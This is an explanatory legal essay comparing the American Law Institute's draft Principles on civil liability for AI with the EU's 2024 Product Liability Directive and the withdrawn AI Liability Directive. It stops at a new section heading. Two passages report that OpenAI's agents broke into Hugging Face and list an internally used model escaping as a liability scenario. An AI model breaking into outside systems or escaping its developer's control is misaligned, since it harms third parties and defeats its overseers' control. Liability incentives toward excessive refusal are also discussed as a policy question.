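# The American Law Institute's AI liability project compared with European Union product liability reform

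## The two projects and the liability law behind them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages their property, the law of civil liability determines who pays. In the United States, this area of law is called tort law, and most of it comes from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is drafting the Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence (the Principles), a text on how tort law applies to AI. The European Union instead adopted legislation in 2024, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products (the 2024 Directive), which makes producers of software and AI liable for defects without proof of fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue.

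Any comparison is therefore between enacted law and an unfinished draft that only the Institute's members and project participants can read. Outsiders know the Principles from the Institute's web pages and from the reporters, the scholars the Institute appoints to write a project. The reporters have described the drafts in public and have also published their own articles, which do not represent the Institute's position.

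### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Suppose the handle of an electric kettle snaps off and boiling water burns the person pouring.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the manufacturer did something a careful company would not have done, such as skipping a routine strength test, and that this lapse led to the burn. If the company tested properly and one bad handle still reached a customer, the claim fails.

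Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Under the broadest form, a kettle manufacturer would pay for every scald its kettles caused, even when the user tripped over the cord. American courts apply liability this broad to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but not to ordinary household goods.

Product liability is a narrower kind of strict liability. The injured person must prove that the product had a safety defect, but not how the defect came about. For example, a kettle whose handle breaks in normal use is defective, however well the factory ran. Design defects are harder to judge. If every kettle in the range has the same thin handle because a thicker one would have cost more, an American court will usually weigh the danger against the cost of a safer design. It would do much the same in a negligence case, so the two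 kinds of claim differ less than their names suggest.

The strict rule also covers only products. If an electrician repairs the kettle badly, the customer has to prove negligence, because a repair is a service. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, the lead reporter on the Principles, gave a reason for this division in a May 2026 interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. A manufacturer's safety decisions are "baked into the product", so a court can judge the kettle without judging the manufacturer's conduct, whereas it can judge a service only by the provider's conduct.

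### Why AI makes these rules harder to apply

Software is less clearly a product than a physical good such as a kettle. Geistfeld said in the same interview that when the Institute restated American product liability law in the 1990s, it left software out because there were too few relevant cases, and it told courts to decide for themselves whether software was a product. AI makes the question harder because everything an AI system outputs is information, and courts have tended to treat the content of information as a service. Geistfeld's article of October 2026, whose abstract appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), compares an AI companion that allegedly drew a teenager into a fatal emotional dependency with a system that writes short stories. Both produce only words, so without some theory of which words count as a product, strict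 liability covers either both systems or neither.

A court that settles this question still has to decide whether the system was defective or its provider careless, which is difficult when the system is opaque. An engineer can examine a broken handle under a microscope, but the developer of a modern AI model may be unable to explain why a given request led to a given answer, because the model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, on the ALI Adviser, a commentary site about the Institute's projects, carries the abstract of an article on the problem. The abstract reports that many tort scholars have concluded that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove either negligence or a defect, in which case mainstream theory would make commercial distributors of AI strictly liable. The article argues against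 that step because of its effect on the cost of insurance. Geistfeld accepts that the "black box" is a real obstacle in some cases but thinks people overstate how many.

A general-purpose model also has a wider range of uses than a product like a kettle, whose manufacturer can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. The same model may draft letters and interpret medical scans, and an error rate that is harmless in one task can kill in the other. Negligence law requires care against foreseeable dangers, which raises the question of what the model's developer ought to foresee. Geistfeld said in the interview that a provider need only anticipate general categories of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. For example, a company that trains a diagnostic model only on white men can foresee that it will do badly with other patients.

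Long supply chains make it hard to tell which company was at fault. One company trains the base model, another may train it further on specialised data, a third may add filters and sell the result, and a hospital or bank may run it. Geistfeld calls this a "system stack" and contrasts it with the older pattern in which a parts supplier sells to a manufacturer and the manufacturer sells to a shop. Only the base model's developer controls its original training data, while often only the company that deals with users can monitor the system. A duty to "monitor" or to "use good data" therefore means little until it is assigned to a particular company. In the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld also lists the growing autonomy of AI systems and the wide use of open-source code in base models as difficulties.

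### The American Law Institute, its Restatements and its Principles

The American Law Institute was founded in 1923. According to its *About ALI*, a committee of prominent judges, lawyers and teachers had found American law too uncertain and too complex, partly because it varied so much between jurisdictions. The committee's remedy was the Restatement, a text that summarizes existing case law as rules. Courts often follow Restatements but are not required to. In *A Brief Introduction to the American Law Institute*, Liu (2024) reported more than 90,000 citations of the Restatement of Torts, two thirds of them in state courts. Liu is a justice of the California Supreme Court and a member of the Institute's governing Council.

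Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, which Geistfeld estimates ran to about 14 pages, launched the American regime of strict product liability. By the 1990s courts had decided so many cases under it that the Institute needed more than 300 pages to restate them.

The Institute writes Principles, unlike Restatements, mainly for legislatures, government agencies and private organisations. It addresses them to courts only where an area is so new that it has little settled law. *Toward Clearer Guidance on Drafting Principles of the Law* (2019), a letter Revesz wrote while he was the Institute's director, explains that the two are also worded differently. A Restatement states a rule as a judge would, for example that the members of a company's board are independent, so that a judge can copy it into a decision. Principles state the Institute's own recommendation, in this case that the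 members *should* be independent.

The AI project had to take the form of Principles because, as Geistfeld said at its launch in 2024, there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". The first lawsuits over chatbots and similar systems were largely about copyright and privacy, which are outside the project's scope. Geistfeld later said that a Restatement based on the existing cases would have been "overly skeletal".

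Geistfeld's account of the drafts suggests that they are a hybrid. They have numbered rules, comments and reporters' notes, and he said they read exactly like a Restatement until the notes, where the reporters reason their way to a conclusion instead of citing decisions that reached it. He paraphrased the opening principle as saying that common-law principles of tort liability apply to AI models and systems. That wording states the law as a court would, without a "should", and the reporters seem to be writing for courts at least as much as for legislatures. Geistfeld gave a practical reason for staying close to existing doctrine, which is that courts would have no cause to defer to the Institute's views on ideal policy, because its expertise lies in drawing sound conclusions from existing legal materials. He also doubted that the Institute's members would approve an invented scheme.

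### Where the Principles stand

The Council approved the project in October 2024 and named Geistfeld as reporter. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School joined him as associate reporter, and the two presented the project at the 2025 Annual Meeting. A video of the session is available as the American Law Institute's *Part Three* (2025).

The Institute says the Principles cover only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. It has left defamation, privacy and copyright to separate Restatement projects, and it may consider a wider scope later. Geistfeld said in May 2026 that the reporters were writing first about those who provide AI systems, especially commercial providers, and would then turn to people who harm others by using such systems.

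The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes how a text becomes official. The reporters write a Preliminary Draft. The advisers, whom the Institute selects for their knowledge or perspective, comment on it, as does the Members Consultative Group, which any interested member may join. A revised version goes to the Council as a Council Draft. If the Council agrees, the reporters prepare a Tentative Draft for the whole membership, which debates it and votes at the Annual Meeting each May. Either the Council or the membership can send a text back. A text becomes the Institute's position only when both have approved it, and the American Law Institute (2025) cautions that a section "may change drastically" before then.

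The Principles are still early in this process. Members voted on seven other projects at the May 2026 Annual Meeting, and the American Law Institute's newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), listed the AI project as ongoing. The advisers and the members' group met online on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, according to the Institute's notice of that meeting. The Institute's *Council Meeting* lists the Council's autumn session for 15 and 16 October. Yet on 4 December the project's page, the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, still recorded no Council decision except the one that began the work. The Institute had also called the advisers and the members' group to Philadelphia for 30 October to review a new Preliminary Draft, so at least part of the text was still at the first stage. The membership can vote on it in May 2027 at the earliest.

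The project is moving quickly by the Institute's standards. Members' groups normally meet no more than once a year, but this one had two meetings scheduled within about four months. Geistfeld, the project's reporter, spoke of a "need for speed" because the technology moves so fast, but also said that a bound volume of the whole would take "easily a decade". He expects the project to have influence well before then because courts will cite preliminary drafts. However, the American Law Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that Preliminary and Council Drafts "should not be cited", since they are not public and do not give the Institute's position. The first version a lawyer can properly cite in court is a Tentative Draft that has passed both votes.

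The text changes during the closed stage. Geistfeld said that the first attempt to draw a line between products and services had a lukewarm reception, and that he and Ramakrishnan then redrew it.

### The people involved, and their European connections

AI companies have been involved in the project from the beginning. Geistfeld traces it to a conference in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT. The Carnegie Foundation and the RAND Corporation held the conference because they were concerned that the industry was not taking safety seriously enough. Many in the industry assumed that nothing would bind them until Congress acted, and Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars were there to tell them that they were already subject to tort liability. Some companies then wanted to know more exactly what the law required of them, and Geistfeld wrote the proposal to the Institute with people from the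 industry and from Carnegie.

The project has roughly 60 advisers, by Geistfeld's count. They now include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as federal and state judges, lawyers in private practice and many professors of tort law. Readers may reasonably question whether companies should help write the rules of their own liability. Geistfeld replies that a one-sided text would carry less weight, so the Institute has its own reasons to keep the group broad. The procedure also offers some protection, because the advisers as a group only comment, while the Council and the membership decide whether to approve the text.

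Two of the advisers teach in the European Union: Gerhard Wagner at Humboldt University in Berlin and Christiane Wendehorst at the University of Vienna. The members' group includes others, such as Jean-Sébastien Borghetti of Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas and Miquel Martin-Casals of the University of Girona. The Institute has also worked with the European Law Institute on principles for the data economy, and the two are now drafting principles on biometrics.

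After Geistfeld published an article on self-driving cars, the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, consulted him while it was developing the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems. The Commission wanted to know how the United States regulated AI, and he recalled that there was very little regulation at the time. He thinks the Europeans are well ahead but wonders whether they moved too quickly, because they had self-driving cars and similar systems in mind and had to adjust when generative AI arrived. He said that they, like the Institute, were struggling with where to draw the line between products and services.

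### What a directive is

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve by a given date, and each state writes that result into its own law. Some directives set only a minimum standard, while others do not allow states to be stricter or more lenient. Someone in Lyon injured by a defective product will sue under French law in a French court, which must interpret that law as far as possible in line with the directive. If the directive's meaning is in doubt, the court can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer applies to courts in all 27 member states.

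Each state's courts will be free to adopt, alter or ignore any section of the Principles, and the United States Supreme Court does not settle disagreements between states about their own tort law.

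## The European approach: the 2024 Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Union has held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, and its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends that regime to software. In recital 2, part of the directive's opening statement of reasons, the legislators call liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technological production. They took that claim almost word for word from the 1985 directive and do not argue for it at length. The usual argument is that some products will injure people however careful the manufacturer is, and that the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers through the price, while the injured person cannot.

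The legislators revised the product liability rules because companies and courts were unsure what the word "product" covered, and injured people had trouble gathering evidence about complex technology. They wanted claimants to have the same protection whatever technology hurt them. They also expected legal certainty to encourage the use of AI, though they cite no evidence for that prediction. They wanted companies to face one set of rules across the single market, so Article 3 forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's, except where the Directive expressly allows it.

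### Software and AI as products

Suppose a phone app reads a diabetic's glucose sensor and uses AI to recommend insulin doses. It recommends ten times the right dose, and the user ends up in hospital.

The app is a product under the 2024 Directive, because Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays by subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive does not generally cover services, but a digital service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls the service and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, as with the live traffic data in a navigation system.

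Recital 13 also states that information is not a product. The Court of Justice had already taken that view in 2021, when it held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A wrong dose from the insulin app would probably count as a software defect rather than information, because calculating doses is what the software does. A general-purpose chatbot that recommends the same dose in conversation is a harder case. A court could treat the answer as the result of defective software or as information, like the newspaper column, and the Directive has no rule for choosing between the two. European courts therefore still face part of the problem that Geistfeld describes in American law.

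Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper research and innovation. Uploading code to a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The exemption ends if the supplier charges a price, or collects personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that software instead of the volunteers who wrote it.

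The Directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so a zero price alone does not exempt a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses in Austria, thinks a free tool on a company's own website probably would not qualify for the exemption. Companies that publish the weights of their AI models for free while selling related services face the same uncertainty on a larger scale.

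### Who can claim, and for what damage

Only natural persons can claim compensation under Article 5 of the 2024 Directive. A company cannot claim if an AI agent damages its systems, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person may take over that person's claim.

Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of damage, including death and personal injury. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which Recital 21 describes as a certified condition that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Merely being upset by a chatbot would not qualify, but depression diagnosed in a teenager after months of using an AI companion could. Liability would also require the companion to be defective.

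Damage to property also counts, except for damage to the defective product itself and to property that the owner uses only for work. The 1985 directive made claimants bear the first 500 euros of property damage, and the new one drops that threshold. The new directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the data are not used for work at all. If faulty software ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for any files used even partly for work. Someone who can restore the files from a backup at no cost usually has no loss that the directive compensates.

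Compensation covers all financial losses resulting from these kinds of damage, such as medical bills and lost income. Whether it also covers pain and suffering depends on national law. Member states may not cap total compensation, although the 1985 directive let them do so for injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Under recital 24, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

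An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### When a product is defective

Under Article 7 of the 2024 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Expected safety is judged by what the public at large may expect, not by the injured person's own hopes or the manufacturer's efforts. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, with some help from Articles 9 and 10 on evidence and proof. American courts apply a different test to most design defects, which the next section covers.

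Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists several that matter for AI, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The legislators reason in recital 32 that people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable for the harm it causes. If the insulin app learns from its user's habits and drifts towards dangerous doses, its developer cannot escape liability by arguing that nobody programmed it to do so.

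Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements also count in deciding whether a product is defective, and a product may be defective simply because it is too easy to hack. Article 13 allows the manufacturer's liability to be reduced if the injured person carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm, but not because a criminal exploited the weakness.

Warnings give a manufacturer limited protection. Under recital 31, a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not make a dangerous dosing app safe. However, releasing a better version of a product does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

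These factors do not settle how many errors the public must accept from a system that is never perfectly reliable. An insulin app might recommend a tenfold overdose once in a million uses and still do better than most patients manage alone. Some courts may compare the app with human performance, some may compare it with competing apps, and others may hold that such an overdose is never acceptable. Comparison with competing apps would bring the European test close to a judgment about reasonable design, while refusing to accept any such overdose would make liability strict in practice as well as in name. Recital 30 suggests high expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but most uses of AI are less critical.

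### Who is liable along the supply chain

Under Article 8 of the 2024 Directive, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components as well as for its own work. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. If the insulin app is built on another company's AI model and a flaw in the model made the app defective, the injured person can sue either company for the full amount. The companies can then divide the cost between themselves. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions.

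Someone in the EU may have no practical way to sue a manufacturer abroad, so Article 8 also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider, which handles tasks such as storing and dispatching the goods, is liable instead. A shop becomes liable only if it fails to name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads customers to believe that it, or a trader under its control, is the seller.

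Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. This could include a business that retrains an open model for medical use. But Article 4 treats modifications that a manufacturer authorises as within its control, so a developer that sells customers the right to adapt its model may remain liable for the adapted versions.

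A hospital that only uses an AI system is not among the liable parties listed in Article 8, so a patient would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence. If the hospital develops a system for its own use, however, it counts as a manufacturer.

### Defences and the duty to keep software safe

Article 11 of the 2024 Directive sets out the defences, which the defendant must prove. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, if the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, or if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This last defence suits products that don't change after they leave the factory, such as kettles, better than software, which the developer can go on changing for years.

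The legislators therefore removed the defence for defects that arise from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the insulin app was safe when it went on sale and a later update introduced the dosing error, its developer is liable. The developer is also liable if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates (Recital 51), but if a company stops providing them while it still can, it bears the risk of any resulting injuries.

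The most contested defence covers development risks. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect at the relevant time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the manufacturer itself knew. For products that stay within the manufacturer's control, the relevant time includes the whole period of control. If an app has a flaw that nobody could have discovered at launch, its developer may lose the defence once researchers publish a method that would have exposed the flaw while the developer still controls the app.

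It is uncertain how far this defence protects AI companies. A developer may be unable to predict which question will produce a dangerous answer, yet know that its model sometimes gives one. If the "defect" is this general tendency, the defence fails because anyone could have discovered it. If the defect is the hidden cause of a single answer, the defence might succeed, and liability would be much less strict. Recital 32, on unexpected behaviour, supports treating the general tendency as the defect, but recitals only guide interpretation, while the defence is in the binding text.

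Article 18 lets member states opt out of the development risk defence. They may keep existing rules that exclude it, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive. They may also exclude it for new categories of product if they can justify this on public interest grounds. A state could therefore hold manufacturers of medical AI liable even for undiscoverable defects.

### When the new rules apply

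The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which is unclear about software. An AI system released in November 2026 could still come under the new rules later, because recital 40 treats a system that changes substantially, through an update or its own learning, as newly supplied when it changes.

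National law must be in place by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany has passed its law. The government's bill covers software and AI systems (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The final vote in the German parliament was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the bill had passed, according to a press release that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky).

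Austria was much further behind. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, Januschewsky found no sign on the parliament's website that the government had introduced a bill. Late adoption makes it hard for claimants to rely on the new rules, because nobody can sue a private company directly under a directive, and courts can interpret the old national law to fit the directive only as far as its wording allows.

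### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

A bank turns down a loan because its AI scoring system gives low scores to applicants with foreign names. The applicant has suffered no injury or property damage, and the bank uses the system but did not make it, so the applicant has no claim under the 2024 Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have covered cases like this. The European Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, alongside its plan to revise product liability.

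The proposal would have kept liability based on fault under national law, rather than introducing strict liability. Claimants could have sought compensation for whatever harm that law covers, which can include discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies as well as individuals could have sued, and the defendants could have been users of AI systems as well as their providers. The proposal would have changed how claimants proved their case. *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the proposal, describes two main measures.

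The first, disclosure, would have let national courts order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The AI Act defines which systems are high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The applicant would first have had to ask the system's provider or the company using it, such as a bank, for the evidence, and then show the court that the claim was plausible. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed a breach of its duty of care unless the defendant showed otherwise.

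The second measure was a rebuttable presumption about causation. AI adds a step to a negligence claim because the defendant's carelessness affects the system's output, which then causes the harm. An outsider can rarely prove that the carelessness affected the output. The applicant would have had to show that the bank had breached its legal duties by feeding the system unsuitable data, that this had probably influenced the score, and that the score had led to the refusal. The court would then have presumed that the bank's fault produced the score unless the bank proved otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

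The applicant would still have had to prove fault, which is often the hardest part. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, argued in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023) that both of the Commission's proposals moved in the right direction but were a "half-hearted approach", because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. He wanted a comprehensive framework for AI liability that also dealt with discrimination. In 2020 the Parliament had passed a resolution by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, that called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Victims would then not have needed to prove either fault or a defect. The Commission chose a more cautious proposal, which was later withdrawn.

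### The withdrawal

The Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the AI Act had passed, and the Commission then updated the text in July 2024. Hacker's study for the Parliament appeared that September. According to the European Parliament, Hacker recommended that the directive also cover general-purpose AI and other software, and that the EU turn it into a regulation to prevent national differences. The legal affairs committee, where Voss was in charge of the proposal, held a hearing on 30 January 2025.

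Twelve days later, on 11 February, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to propose something else. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the decision as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

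Voss called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would benefit large technology companies. There was also some reason to think agreement was still possible. Poland, which chaired the Council of member states' governments in the first half of 2025, had shown interest in continuing, and the Parliament planned a final vote for February 2026. But the Parliament was divided. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The withdrawal became official with a notice in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

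### The dispute over bringing the rules back

Debate resumed a year later, partly because AI agents had begun to cause trouble on their own. The Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal had left and the case for a new European approach on *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast of 18 October (Jahangir, 2026). Four days later, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in a full session of the Parliament.

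Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to revive the directive, Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and whose manufacturer has to pay. The comparison works better for injuries than for discrimination, since the 2024 Directive already treats a dangerous AI system much like a dangerous charger. Van Sparrentak also called for a law that covers the testing and development of AI, where the gap is clearer. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the 2024 Directive because it is a company. The directive also lets a developer defend itself by proving that it had not yet put a system on the market or into service. The old AI Liability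 Directive would have helped such a company only if it could establish fault.

The centre-right replied that Europe needs less regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who had led the Parliament's work on a package that weakened and delayed parts of the AI Act, said the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. This does not fully answer the demand for liability rules, because the Act imposes duties that regulators enforce and gives injured people no right to compensation. The internal market committee's objection that new rules were premature is stronger. At the time of the Parliament's debate, the 2024 Directive did not yet apply to any product, so no court had shown how much harm from AI it would leave uncompensated.

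## The American approach: reasonable care, with a limited role for strict liability

The draft Principles begin by applying ordinary tort law to AI. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor in May 2026 that the next section requires reasonable care from anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model or system. On its face, this duty also covers a developer that gives its model away outside any business. The 2024 Directive exempts such a developer if the model is open-source.

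Much of what reasonable care requires would come from familiar cases. Geistfeld compared choosing a model's architecture to designing a car's frame, which usually involves trade-offs that courts have long experience judging. Monitoring is closer to ordinary human conduct, since a person who can see a risky activity and control it has to take reasonable steps. New state laws may also help courts decide what is reasonable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to disclose their safety measures, and Geistfeld would like liability rules to use that information to encourage a "race to the top".

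Geistfeld described an AI agent that handles one side of an online transaction as a case in which the black box would not matter. A company uses such an agent to save labour, not to improve safety, and the people who deal with it need to be able to predict its behaviour. He finds it plausible that the agent should have to act as a reasonable person would. A court could then judge what the agent did, just as it judges a driver without examining the driver's brain. Where the inner workings do matter, he suspects that the law will need "targeted rules of strict liability" to overcome the lack of evidence.

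The human standard may be stricter than it sounds. If a company must pay whenever its agent falls short of that standard, it is liable even if it built and tested the agent with great care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which does not represent the Institute's views, Ramakrishnan classifies proposals of this kind as strict liability under another name. The two reporters' published views are therefore not fully consistent, and Geistfeld did not say how the drafts would resolve the difference.

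### Product or service

People injured by software usually claim both negligence and product liability, and the court has to decide whether the product liability claim is available. Courts used to treat a product as a tangible object. According to Geistfeld, New York's highest court had no reason to define "product" until a few years ago.

Geistfeld's test is whether the safety decisions are built into the thing itself. The insulin app's dosing formula easily passes because an expert can run the app and check whether the doses are safe. Employees' review of suspicious chatbot conversations does not pass, because a court can only evaluate how well the employees did their job.

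Information is harder to classify. In the early social media cases, Geistfeld said, courts allowed product claims about the method of delivery but not about content, which is little help when an AI system's content caused the harm. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes an older case in which people fell severely ill after relying on a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, but it accepted earlier rulings that aeronautical charts were products. An AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and it is unclear whether its answer was more like the book or the chart. The European Court of Justice faced a similar question in the case about the horseradish column.

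Sharkey, who teaches at New York University, proposes that courts instead ask whether a system is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm. Under that test, ChatGPT would look like a product, while a model trained on one law firm's files to imitate its work would look more like a service.

American courts are divided on whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan considers the question open, though he notes several recent decisions that favour treating it as one. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and a federal trial court in Florida did the same with Character.AI's chatbot in a case that the parties later settled. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product claims over some features of social media platforms, but a state judge there rejected them and let only the negligence claims proceed.

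### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's article concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots, agents and other systems. He imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to repay the stolen money, even though the model had only taught programming well.

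His main objection is that a developer that must pay for all the harm its model does, but cannot charge for all the good, will hold back useful abilities. Someone who asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe usually has a good reason, but a few people will use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer liable for each of those injuries would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified.

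The law professor Gabriel Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments should subsidise beneficial activities and leave strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not make the developer more willing to answer a risky question. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would, and governments are unlikely to design thousands of those. This seems right for medical questions, but it is less persuasive for harms that could be prevented without losing a useful feature, such as a chatbot's encouragement of a suicidal teenager. Ramakrishnan treats those harms differently.

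He admits that negligence can also make developers too cautious, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. But judges in negligence cases can dismiss weak claims early or rule that the defendant owed no duty, and he thinks they should often do so when the claim is about misuse.

Another of his arguments concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause one trillion dollars in damage and the other five trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chances of surviving a disaster, because a jury is more likely to find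 that it took reasonable care. This incentive works only if juries can tell the two levels of care apart. Negligence also leaves victims with nothing when the company that caused the disaster was careful.

Product liability has gaps of its own, since it covers only products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan lists several ways in which a model could do harm without that:

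- a thief steals a badly protected model;
- an enemy intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for testing;
- a developer publishes a model for free with no commercial motive;
- a developer lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy;
- a model that the developer uses only internally escapes, as OpenAI's did before it broke into Hugging Face.

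Negligence can cover all of these. The 2024 Directive has similar gaps because it too applies only if a product reaches the market or enters service. Even the duty in the draft Principles, as Geistfeld paraphrased it, does not obviously cover theft or internal use, although the opening principle that ordinary tort law applies presumably does.

Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability would focus juries on the wrong thing. A typical California instruction on design defects tells jurors to consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design. If the complaint is that the developer skipped a safety test, or that its staff ignored warnings about a user, there may be no design to compare. Sharkey has argued elsewhere that jurors can consider choices about data and testing in a product case. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the instructions will distort how much weight jurors give those choices.

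He is still open to a narrow form of strict product liability for flagrant failures, such as a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. A failure that bad usually means someone was careless, so the rule would seldom punish a careful developer. But he would prefer to get most of the same result through negligence law, by letting a jury infer carelessness from the failure itself.

### Who pays for the insurance

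In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld, again writing for himself, objects to a broad strict liability rule that would make commercial distributors of AI pay for all the injuries it causes. His objection starts from the fact that many injured people already have insurance. If a household robot breaks its owner's wrist, for example, the owner's health insurer pays for the treatment, and the robot company's liability insurer then pays damages for the same injury. Customers bear both costs, through their health premiums and the price of the robot.

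People pay for more of this double cover as liability widens. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer than negligence would, because injured people find negligence hard to prove, but he argues that they could still end up worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth. The size of the effect will vary because some health insurers recover their money from the damages, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs.

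Other scholars draw the opposite conclusion from the same insurance system. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, points out that health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid them. Logue would therefore make manufacturers and companies that deploy AI pay for all physical injuries from its use, regardless of fault. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated. Existing policies cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and they expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did, into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that companies will be unable to buy cover, as Ramakrishnan does about misuse, but it does not address Geistfeld's objection that people would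 pay for too much cover.

### Section 402A and the perfection tax

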